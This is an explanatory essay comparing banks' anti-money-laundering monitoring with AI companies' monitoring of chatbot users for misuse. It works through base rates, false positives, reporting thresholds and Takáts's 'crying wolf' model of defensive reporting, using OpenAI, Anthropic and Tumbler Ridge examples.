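# What bank monitoring for money laundering teaches about detecting AI misuse

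## How banks and AI companies monitor their customers

Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime through accounts, businesses or property until the money looks honestly earned. Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require banks and similar firms to check customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions to the state. American banks have worked under such laws since the 1970s. AI chatbot companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now do something similar under far less legal regulation. They scan what users write for signs of crime or violence, close accounts, and sometimes call the police. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes misuse monitoring in AI as "nascent" and points to AML as one of the older fields with fairly mature methods.

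A mature monitoring system may still fail. The question for both industries is whether a firm that monitors all its customers can find real misuse without flagging many innocent people, harming privacy or shutting out whole groups. Banks have monitored their customers long enough to provide evidence on each point. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on how alike the two systems are, which is easiest to see by following one person through each.

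### One bank customer

When a woman opens an account for her restaurant, the bank must first establish who she is and, if a company owns the restaurant, which people own or control it. These are the know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists identity checks among the basic duties of US banks, along with due diligence for as long as the customer stays.

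The bank then gives her a risk rating. Restaurants take a lot of cash, which raises the rating, and a high rating brings more questions about where the money comes from. These ratings are based on averages. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a new account with a foreign holder. Banks commonly associate that combination with laundering, but many international students also fit it.

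Once the account is open, software checks her transactions against a set of rules. If she deposits more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR), whether or not anything looks wrong. Suppose she instead deposits $9,500 on Monday, $9,400 on Tuesday and $9,600 on Wednesday. No day's total requires a CTR, but the pattern looks like structuring, which means splitting a transaction to stay below a reporting threshold and is itself a crime. The software raises an alert, an automated signal that somebody should examine the account.

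An analyst reviews the alert by comparing the deposits with what the bank already knows about the business. If a restaurant of that size plausibly takes in about $9,500 a day, the analyst closes the alert and the customer never hears of it. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes copying this arrangement for AI tools in biology, and emphasizes having a person decide what the software's signals mean.

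If the analyst cannot explain the deposits, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit, which receives and analyses such reports. The bank needs only suspicion and does not have to show that a crime took place. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) describes suspicion as the link between private monitoring and public investigation. It also observes that there is often no stable definition, in advance, of what counts as suspicious. Two careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same restaurant's deposits are suspicious.

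FinCEN stores the report in a database. GAO counted 327 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies with direct access to it, and in 2023 nine federal agencies had agreements to download the data into their own systems. A detective may open an investigation because of the report, find it years later while investigating the restaurant, or never read it. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer that it filed the report. It may close her account without a criminal charge or a court's finding.

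### The law behind the bank's checks

The US Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, and the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions in 1972. Regulators did not enforce the rules, and few banks complied, until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Reporting then rose sharply, and customers tried harder to evade it, according to Egan and Heim (2023) in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

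Later laws also regulated banks' internal procedures. A 1992 act allowed the Treasury to set minimum standards for AML programs: internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made these programs mandatory and added rules on identifying customers. Congress asked for more routine feedback among banks, regulators and police in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, enacted on 1 January 2021. FinCEN (2026) recounts this history in a proposal published in April 2026, after half a century of reporting, to rewrite the program rules and make the programs more effective.

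Other countries run much the same process because they follow the same standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven set up in 1989, issues 40 recommendations that member countries carry out through their own laws. It also names countries with weak safeguards so that banks elsewhere take extra care with customers from them. Egan and Heim write that 166 financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. AI companies have no equivalent of either organisation.

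### One AI user

Suppose a man complains to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about a former employer. His complaints grow angrier over several evenings, and then he asks how people get past the security desk in an office building. The chatbot may refuse to answer. Separately, a misuse classifier, a model that scores requests or conversations for prohibited use, may flag the exchange. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers among the company's automated tools, along with reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI also looks for patterns that no single message would reveal, within one long conversation or across several. This account-level monitoring serves the same purpose as the bank's rule about a run of deposits.

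Trained staff then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant earlier behaviour. If the man is writing a thriller, the reviewer dismisses the flag. If he has broken the rules, OpenAI can warn him, limit his account or close it, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. If it bans him, it may also close his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* describes similar penalties for users of its chatbot Claude, from warnings to suspensions to bans. Users can appeal a ban.

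A small share of cases goes on to a deeper investigation. OpenAI refers a user to the police when it judges that the user poses an "imminent and credible" danger to other people, even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time. The company itself decides whether to make a referral. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI did not disclose how many users or conversations these involved, or how many led to an arrest. Anthropic also makes referrals. Constantin (2026), in *'You are never truly anonymous'*, described the arrest of a Florida woman after Anthropic reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office.

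Police can also make the first contact by asking the company for user data. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) allows disclosure under valid legal process, or when the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

US law obliges online providers that learn of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports on to police. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic sent 15,079. This is the closest thing in AI to a bank's SAR, with a standing legal duty, one central recipient and a large flow of reports. The detection problem is much easier, though. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of Anthropic's reports, and a match with a known image is much less open to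 dispute than a judgment about the angry man's conversation.

### Counting the errors

Both systems can flag innocent people and miss guilty ones. In an invented example, a firm has 10,000 users, 100 of whom misuse the service, and its monitoring flags 278 users.

| | Real misuse | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

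The base rate is the share of all users who misuse the service (here 100 of 10,000, or 1%). Recall is the share of those misusers whom the monitoring flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of innocent users whom it flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged users who are misusing the service (80 of 278, or about 29%). People easily confuse precision with the false-positive rate. This firm could truthfully say that it flags only 2% of its innocent users, even though about seven in ten of the users it flags are innocent.

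No real firm can fill in the whole table, because it can investigate the 278 people it flagged but learns about misuse among the other 9,722 only if evidence of it emerges later. Bank data have this weakness throughout. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* warns that the labels on supposedly innocent transactions may be noisy or incomplete, and that suspected laundering makes up only a small fraction of transactions. Recall is therefore usually the hardest of these figures to measure.

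The figures also depend on what is counted. SARs should have higher precision than alerts, because analysts discard the weakest alerts before filing. For AI companies, a false-positive rate that is tiny per request can be large per user, because a person who sends thousands of harmless requests gives the classifier thousands of chances to make a mistake.

### Payments and conversations

The table below compares the US bank process with the practice of the large AI companies. It excludes child sexual abuse material except where noted.

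| | Banks | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm observes | Verified identity, balances, and the amounts, dates and parties of payments | What the user writes and uploads, the model's replies and patterns of use, often without a verified identity |
| Legal duty | Check customers, run an AML program, file CTRs and SARs | No general federal duty to report a user's misuse to police; a duty to report child sexual abuse material |
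| Who receives reports | FinCEN, whose database police can search | A police force or the FBI, in cases the company selects; NCMEC for child abuse material |
| Secrecy | The bank may not tell the customer about a SAR | Company policy decides; users may get notice of a ban and can appeal |
| Penalty for missing a case | Fines and orders from regulators, prosecution in grave cases | Mostly public blame and the risk of lawsuits |
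| Feedback | Sparse enough that Congress asked for more in the 2020 act | Appeals expose some wrong bans; OpenAI has given no count of what its referrals led to |

The largest difference is that banks see payments, while AI companies see what people write. A bank analyst can tell almost nothing about the purpose of a $9,500 deposit from the deposit itself. Chatbot users may state their purpose outright, so a reviewer at an AI company should be able to judge it better. But the reviewer also reads things no bank employee would come across. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, points out that people use chatbots as therapists and close friends, so tying their conversations to a verified identity could expose very private matters.

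The content of a customer's activity helps with monitoring only as far as somebody can interpret it. Feldman and colleagues start from protein design, where interpretation often fails. Software can compare a newly designed protein with known pathogens, but it cannot reliably predict whether a truly new design is dangerous. Violent talk is similarly hard to interpret, since the same sentence may come from a novelist, a frightened relative or someone planning an attack. A bank has a record of a launderer's payment, which is itself part of the crime, whereas an AI company that sees a user talk about violence usually has to guess whether a crime will follow.

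A bank also knows roughly what to expect from a customer. The restaurant owner told it what her business was, and months of transactions show what a normal week looks like, so an analyst can check whether her deposits fit the business. Most chatbot users declare no purpose, and they may ask about tax law, chemistry and a divorce in the same afternoon. This makes it much less clear what an AI company should compare the angry man's question with.

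### Who proposed borrowing from banks

Some proposals to bring bank-style checks into AI target the firms that rent computing power ("compute") to build models, while others target the people who use finished models. Checks on the builders drew attention in Washington first. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for methods inspired by know-your-customer (KYC) checks before Egan and Heim set out a detailed plan in October 2023. They wanted US cloud companies to verify any customer who rented enough compute to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The cloud company would identify the customer's owners, report customers who matched a high-risk profile and refuse service where the government required it. It would not need to look at customers' code or data, because its billing records show how many hours of chip time each customer has bought.

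Egan and Heim drew both methods and warnings from banking. They expected some customers to use a form of structuring, splitting a large computing project into pieces below the threshold and spreading them over several providers. Providers would have to share information to detect this, and antitrust law might prevent them from doing so.

Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* reported in September 2023 that the Biden administration was considering such a requirement. The administration later proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud providers. Lawfare reported that officials hoped to finish it before the end of 2024, but they did not. Evidence of the rule's status after that is limited. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a post by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, was online in May 2026 and still described the rule as something that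 "could" come.

Even a finished rule would have been little help in working out how to monitor chatbot users. At the threshold Egan and Heim suggested, it would have covered only a handful of models, and the customers behind them would have been well-funded organisations with lawyers. A cloud company could have examined each customer by hand. Chatbot companies have hundreds of millions of users, most of them private individuals, and monitoring them means examining their conversations.

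For those users, BlueDot Impact sketched a scheme much closer to a bank's. An AI company whose models had harmful capabilities, such as in biology or hacking, would verify customers' identity, ask what they intended to do, draw up a risk profile, monitor inputs and outputs, and send SARs to law enforcement. BlueDot Impact wrote that no such scheme existed. The large companies have since adopted parts of it on their own terms, mainly monitoring and reports to police, while identity checks for access to models are still debated separately.

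Feldman and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal, which covers AI tools that design proteins. A university or company would vouch for each researcher, software would screen the designs, and the tool's host would watch for behaviour that did not fit the declared project. If a researcher working on an influenza vaccine generated sequences that resemble viral proteins, a reviewer would let the work continue. The same sequences would prompt a closer review if the researcher had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes. This gives the host a stated purpose against which to judge behaviour, which banks have and chatbot companies lack. The proposal relies on admitting only people with an institution behind them, and Feldman and colleagues accept that general-purpose chatbots are different.

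The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of certain models to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The department would report the most serious incidents to Congress.

Canada took up the question after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT but not told the police. In June the federal government introduced a bill that would regulate AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission, as Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) sets out. British Columbia had asked for a duty to report violent content to police, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the bill left this out, according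 to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, had explained in February why such a duty would be hard to write into law. She told The Canadian Press for *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that each AI company currently sets its own policy on when to inform the police. Parliament could replace those policies with a law, but she said a law that made companies report every suspicion would be "just not workable".

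## What base rates and reporting incentives predict

Serious misuse is rare at both banks and AI companies, so most of the people a detector flags may be innocent even if it works well. A firm's incentives can make this problem worse. If a firm is penalized for missing criminals but not for reporting innocent customers, it has good reason to report weak suspicions along with strong ones.

### A single flag

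Suppose an AI service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to serious misusers, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A classifier with 90% recall flags 900 of those 1,000. If it also flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 accounts, it produces 99,990 false flags. Its precision is then 900 out of 100,890, or 0.9%.

Better recall hardly changes this. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 misusers would still have a precision of only 1.0%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 1,000 false flags and raise precision to 47%. But that rate is per account, so if a typical user sends 1,000 requests, the classifier can wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10 million.

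Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. In the paper's example, two break-ins a day leave traces in 20 of a million log entries. If the software flagged all 20 and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless entries, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

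The general formula is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a misuser is to trigger the flag than an innocent user. In the example it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. The flag therefore raises the odds of misuse from 1 to 9,999 to 90 to 9,999, a probability of just under 1%. A ratio of 90 is strong evidence, but not strong enough to overcome initial odds of almost 10,000 to 1 against misuse.

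Laboratory tests can hide the problem. The same classifier would have a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, also calculates precision assuming that 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful. Even 1% is 100 times the base rate in the example above.

A service can raise the base rate by checking selectively. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-stakes moments, such as a large transfer. An AI company might apply its classifier only to accounts that ask about growing pathogens or breaking into networks. Suppose 100,000 accounts do so, including half of the 1,000 misusers. The classifier would flag 450 misusers and 995 innocent users, a precision of 31%, but would miss the 500 misusers outside this group.

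### A second look

Most firms have people review the flags before doing anything drastic. Suppose reviewers correctly keep 80% of the 900 true flags and mistakenly keep 5% of the 99,990 false ones. That leaves 720 misusers and about 5,000 innocent users, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 13%. Recall falls to 72%, because the reviewers dismiss 180 real misusers. They also have to review all of the more than 100,000 flagged accounts.

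Those review figures are too optimistic if reviewers make the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose the classifier flags a chemistry teacher because her questions resemble a bomb-maker's. A reviewer who reads the same questions and knows nothing else about her may well flag her too.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Axelsson cites research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and concludes that most stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. In the example here, 99% are false. Axelsson found no such experiments with computer security staff, and people whose whole job is to read flags may stay alert for longer than plant operators. But a company that assumes they will should check, for instance by slipping known cases of misuse into the queue.

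### Many flags from one account

Account-level monitoring can compensate for weak flags by combining several. Suppose a misuser is only five times as likely as an innocent user to trigger any given flag, and the flags are independent, meaning that triggering one doesn't change an innocent user's chance of triggering another. Each flag then multiplies the odds of misuse by five. Four flags multiply them by 625 and raise the probability of misuse from 1 in 10,000 to about 6%. Six flags multiply them by 15,625 and raise it to about 61%.

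*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that judging users by their history improved detection, assuming the company can trace all of a user's requests to one person.

The number of flags means little without the number of requests. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of a misuser's requests and 1% of an innocent user's. An innocent user who sends 400 requests will collect four flags on average, whereas four flags in ten requests would be alarming. A rule that bans everyone after four flags would therefore mainly ban the service's most active customers.

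The bigger problem is that one person's flags aren't independent. A security researcher who asks how a piece of malware avoids detection will probably ask something similar tomorrow. A biologist who studies toxins will keep asking about toxins, and a crime novelist will ask about more than one murder. Each person's flags have the same innocent cause, their job, so the sixth flag adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Multiplying by five for each flag counts that job six times.

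Suppose 10,000 of the service's 10 million users do legitimate work that triggers flags as often as misuse does. The table shows the probability that an account belongs to a misuser, first if all innocent users are equally likely to trigger flags and then with these 10,000 people included.

| Flags | All innocent users alike | 10,000 innocent users resemble misusers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
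| 4 | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 61% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 98% | 9.1% |

In the last column, the probability never rises above 9.1%, however many flags the company collects, because the 1,000 misusers and 10,000 professionals behave the same way and trigger the same flags. Telling them apart requires a different kind of evidence, such as proof of who each person works for.

Real classifiers make this kind of mistake. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) examined the harmless proteins that a biosecurity classifier wrongly flagged. Each had a clear use in medicine or basic research, but came from venom, acted against microbes or was linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease. A laboratory that develops drugs from venom would set off such a classifier repeatedly. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that one detector flagged innocent cases that resembled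 attacks about three times as often as ordinary innocent ones.

In computer security, even experts may be unable to tell from a request alone whether it is benign. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) used three specialists to help sort requests into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. The ambiguous ones often lacked a key fact, such as whether the owner of the target system had given permission. The researchers kept only the 150 of 300 candidate requests on which all three specialists agreed, so a company's real queue is probably harder to sort than their collection.

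One remedy is to identify the professionals. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that AI companies block risky cybersecurity requests for most users and allow them for researchers who have verified their identity. The company would still monitor those researchers, since someone could steal their credentials. In the table, this moves many of the 10,000 into a separate group with its own base rate, so a flag on anyone else becomes informative again. Banks do something similar when they compare a restaurant's cash deposits with those of other restaurants. Novelists are harder to separate out because they have no professional credentials to check.

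### When a flag justifies action

Suppose a company has worked out a probability, p, that a user is a misuser. Whether it should act depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of acting against an innocent user, and M the harm that acting would prevent if the user really is a misuser. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit, p × M, exceeds the expected cost, (1 − p) × C. Rearranged, the rule is:

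act if p > C ÷ (C + M)

If a false accusation and a missed case are equally bad, the company should act on a flag when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a missed case is 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 1%. Whether a precision of 13% is acceptable therefore depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of a bank that phones a customer before a large transfer. The call is a small nuisance, so the bank can tolerate many more false alarms than if it blocked routine calls.

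Warnings, bans and police referrals need different thresholds for the same reason. The figures below are invented examples, in arbitrary units, for a user suspected of running a fraud. Each row shows only what that step adds to the step above it.

| Step | Cost to an innocent user (C) | Harm prevented if the suspicion is right (M) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Ban | 100 | 400 | 20% |
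| Police referral | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% |

On these figures, the single flag from the start of the section, with a 0.9% probability of misuse, falls just short of justifying a warning. The 13% probability after human review justifies a warning but not a ban. Six independent flags, at 61%, barely justify calling the police. If the users include the 10,000 professionals, the same six flags give 8.6%, and a company that failed to account for those professionals would send police to the homes of roughly ten innocent people for every misuser.

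A company may have good reason to call the police about a suspected plan to kill someone at a probability that would not justify a ban for fraud. If the referral would prevent harm worth 27,000 units, its threshold falls to 10%. A ban would do little to prevent the killing, because the person can make the same plans without a chatbot or with another account.

OpenAI uses separate thresholds for banning an account and referring it to police. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account had met the threshold for a ban in June 2025, but that reviewers did not see the "credible and imminent planning" the company then required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI learned after the shooting that the shooter had also used a second account. The company also sees harm in referring too many people. The law firm Edelson, a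 critic of OpenAI's conduct, reports in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that the company warned of the "distress" a young person might feel if officers arrived unannounced.

A company can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a firm should wait after a signal before acting on it. In simulations, a simplified version of its waiting rule did better than both a policy based on Bayes' rule and policies of acting after a fixed number of signals. Waiting makes sense for a suspected spammer, who can do only a little more harm in another day, but a day's delay could be disastrous with someone who may be about to attack a school.

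This reasoning assumes that whoever sets the threshold counts the harm from both missed launderers and mistaken reports. *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (Govind Nair, INFORMS, 2025) advises banks to report a case when its probability passes a threshold based on their own tolerance for risk. But while a missed launderer may cost the bank millions in fines, the restaurant owner bears most of the harm from a mistaken report. If the bank leaves that harm out of the formula, C shrinks and the threshold falls.

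### The "crying wolf" model

The economist Előd Takáts analyzed how such one-sided penalties affect the reports. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006; journal version Takáts 2011) presented the first formal analysis of money laundering enforcement. The title refers to the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf appeared.

The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which is probably legitimate. The bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a private signal, which is usually high if the transaction is laundering and low if it is legitimate. The signal is sometimes wrong, so a transaction with a low signal could still be laundering.

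The bank then decides whether to file a report, which takes staff time. It cannot pass on the signal itself, so the government learns only whether the bank reported. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and it can look into unreported transactions too. If it proves laundering in a transaction the bank did not report, it fines the bank. Reporting an honest customer costs the bank only the filing.

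Once it has seen its signal, the bank compares the cost of a report with the fine it can expect if it stays silent:

report if cost of reporting < chance of laundering × chance the government proves it × fine

Suppose a report costs $100, the government would prove one in ten cases of unreported laundering, and the chance of laundering is 1 in 100 after a high signal and 1 in 10,000 after a low one. The bank will report high-signal transactions once the fine exceeds $100,000, and low-signal ones too once it exceeds $10 million. Between those amounts it reports only what looks suspicious, which is what the government wants. The lower limit is slightly higher in practice because the fine must also make monitoring worthwhile. If monitoring costs $1 per transaction, the limit rises to about $111,000.

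When the fine is above $10 million, the bank reports every transaction. The chance that a reported transaction is laundering drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000, the same as for transactions in general, so a report no longer helps the government identify laundering. Prosecutions fall to the level they would reach without any reports, but the bank still pays to monitor and file. In the model, society would be better off with no fines than with fines this high.

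If the bank sees only two signals, rising fines eventually push it from reporting some transactions to reporting all of them. With many grades of suspicion, its threshold for reporting would fall gradually as fines rose, and each new batch of reports would be weaker than the last. This defensive reporting is a sensible response to fines that punish only the failure to report, and does not mean the bank has become careless or dishonest.

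The model predicts that when fines become excessive, reports should rise while prosecutions fall. The same can happen with unchanged fines if the government investigates harder, because a bank then runs a greater risk that a missed case will come to light. Takáts therefore concludes that the more harm laundering does, the lower the fine on the bank should be. The government will investigate serious crimes harder anyway, which already puts more pressure on the bank.

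Takáts compared the predictions with American figures. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and reports rose steeply, but money laundering prosecutions had peaked in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN worried that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". One bank had reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. These figures fit the model but don't prove it, because the September 11 attacks changed the priorities of banks, regulators and prosecutors at the same time, and the comparison relies on rough estimates that the amount of laundering had stayed the same. Takáts acknowledged that the evidence was scattered and offered the policy proposals as suggestions.

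The simplest proposal is to lower the fines. Another is a safe harbour, a period in which regulators promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record. Takáts also proposed charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, raising the cost of a report from $100 to $200 would double the fine at which the bank starts to report everything, from $10 million to $20 million. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, since they are meant to make banks think before filing. A fee matters most when reporting is so cheap compared with monitoring that any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything.

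### How well the assumptions fit banks

In a SAR, a real bank describes what it saw rather than just answering yes or no, and a good description lets an investigator tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. Weak reports also do less harm when police look someone up in the database. A detective who searches for the restaurant owner by name finds her report whether the database holds a thousand others or a million. Dilution hurts most when an agency reads incoming reports to decide whom to investigate, which is the use Takáts had in mind.

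It is roughly true that banks are fined only for missed cases. Formally, regulators penalise banks for inadequate procedures, but Takáts argues that they judge those procedures by whether the bank caught what later turned out to be suspicious. Banks still have reasons to avoid false reports, however. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) presents a later model in which false reports can also damage a bank's reputation.

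Takáts also assumes that nobody can check afterwards what the bank knew. If regulators could check, they could excuse a bank that had seen only a low signal. Banks could make this possible by keeping good records. Nair's article proposes that they calculate a probability for each case and keep it as evidence for why they did not file. This works only if regulators accept that a case with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being money laundering will occasionally turn out to be real.

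The model leaves out deterrence, which complicates its criticism of heavy reporting. In the model of dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, deterrence depends on the gap between the probability that a bank reports a guilty customer and the probability that it reports an innocent one, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Suppose the AI service from the start of the section could choose between two settings. With 70% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the gap is about 70 percentage points and precision is 41%. With 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, the gap grows to 89 points but precision falls to 0.9%. A government that cares mainly about deterrence might prefer the second setting, even though it overwhelms investigators and flags 99,000 more innocent people. If the firm reported everybody, however, the gap would be zero and reporting would deter no one.

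Two studies of Italy point in different directions on whether banks cry wolf. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues found signs that they do. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues found that inspections raised reporting and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports (*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, 2019).

### If AI companies had to pay for missed cases

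AI companies may soon learn how such penalties affect them. In September 2026 British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The province alleges that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product. No court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company, according to Parminder Kumar Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026), so the size of the "fine" in Takáts's formula is still unknown.

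AI companies would move towards defensive reporting faster than banks did, for two reasons. Most laundering stays hidden, so a bank that misses a case will probably never hear about it, but a mass shooting is public, and investigators are likely to look at the attacker's chatbot history. Referrals could also become very cheap, since a language model can draft one from the conversation in seconds. Suppose that in the earlier example discovery becomes certain and a report costs $1. The fine at which the firm starts to report low-signal cases falls from $10 million to $10,000, or to $1 million if a low signal means a chance of 1 in a million. Damages for several deaths could exceed either amount.

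This applies mainly to violence. When a chatbot helps a user with a fraud or a cyberattack, investigators may never trace the crime back to the chatbot, so the company's risk looks more like a bank's. Liability could therefore lead companies to refer too many users for angry talk and give too little attention to crimes like fraud and cyberattacks.

Other assumptions fit AI companies less well. A company can send the police the conversation itself, which contains far more information than a bare report. Officers could tell strong cases from weak ones if they had time to read every conversation, but they would not have time to read 100,000. Each referral would also expose a user's private writing to the police. False referrals are more visible than false SARs, because a bank's customer usually never learns about a report, while a family visited by the police will remember it and may tell a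 newspaper.

The records survive as well, so a court can see what the company saw. This should protect a company that had only a weak signal, but it may also count against it, because an ambiguous conversation looks much less ambiguous after a killing. Even without a law requiring reports, a company whose internal emails could end up in a lawsuit might report defensively, referring every case in which any employee had suggested calling the police.

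A law could create the reverse incentive if it made an AI company liable only for dangers it had actually noticed, because the company could then reduce its risk by noticing less. In Takáts's model, a bank can't protect itself this way because the government can fine a bank that never monitored. The seven-day deadline in the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act starts only when a developer discovers dangerous activity. Without a separate duty to look for such activity, a deadline like this gives developers a reason not to look.

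OpenAI has already lowered its threshold. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the shooter's first account under the new criteria. OpenAI began revising the criteria months before the letter and well before British Columbia sued, so the change is poor evidence that it was responding to lawsuits. The change may also have corrected a threshold that was too high. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in one quarter, which is far from the model's extreme case of reporting everyone.

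Takáts's remedies would need some adapting. A fee for each referral would be hard to defend when a life may be at stake. A safe harbour is more promising. Under it, a company that monitored competently, reviewed its flags and recorded its reasons would not be liable for every case it missed. Canada's Bill C-34 could move in that direction, depending on how officials fill in the details. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). To avoid giving these companies the same one-sided incentives as banks, regulators would have to check whether companies following the protocols refer innocent users as well as whether they miss dangerous ones.

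## What audits and official statistics show about bank reports

Takáts's model predicts that heavy fines will fill a financial intelligence unit's database with weak reports. American financial firms filed 4.8 million SARs in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Auditors, agencies and the banks themselves have counted how often bank staff dismiss an alert, how often police open a report and how often a report turns up in a criminal case. None of these counts shows how many of the people in the reports had committed a crime, so they test the prediction only indirectly.

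### From alert to police inquiry

*Getting to Effectiveness*, by the Bank Policy Institute, has the fullest figures from inside banks. The institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018 about their monitoring in 2017. All had assets of about $50 billion or more.

| | Number in 2017 | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that the banks reviewed | about 16 million | |
| SARs that the banks filed | over 640,000 | about 4% |
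| SARs that police followed up | roughly 26,000 | 4% |

The last row is an estimate. Only some of the banks record when law enforcement asks about a SAR, and among those that do, the median share of SARs that drew an inquiry was 4%. Applying that rate to all 640,000 SARs gives about 26,000 inquiries, or one for every 600 or so alerts, but a few very large banks with different rates could change the total considerably. The share of alerts that led to SARs, also 4%, is rough too, because an analyst may combine several alerts into one report.

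A SAR that prompted no inquiry may still describe a real crime. Police may have read it in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, or lacked the staff to pursue it. An inquiry doesn't prove guilt either. The institute also had an interest in the result, because it calls the current rules "outdated and misaligned" and wants the government to change them. The counts of alerts and SARs are fairly clear-cut, but the follow-up rate depends on what each bank treats as an inquiry and whether it keeps a record.

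The 19 banks in the survey rated about 2.36 million customers as high-risk. At the median bank, roughly 6% of these customers were the subject of a SAR, and law enforcement inquired about 0.3% of them. A restaurant owner rated high-risk therefore answers extra questions about her cash, even though her bank files no report on most customers with that rating.

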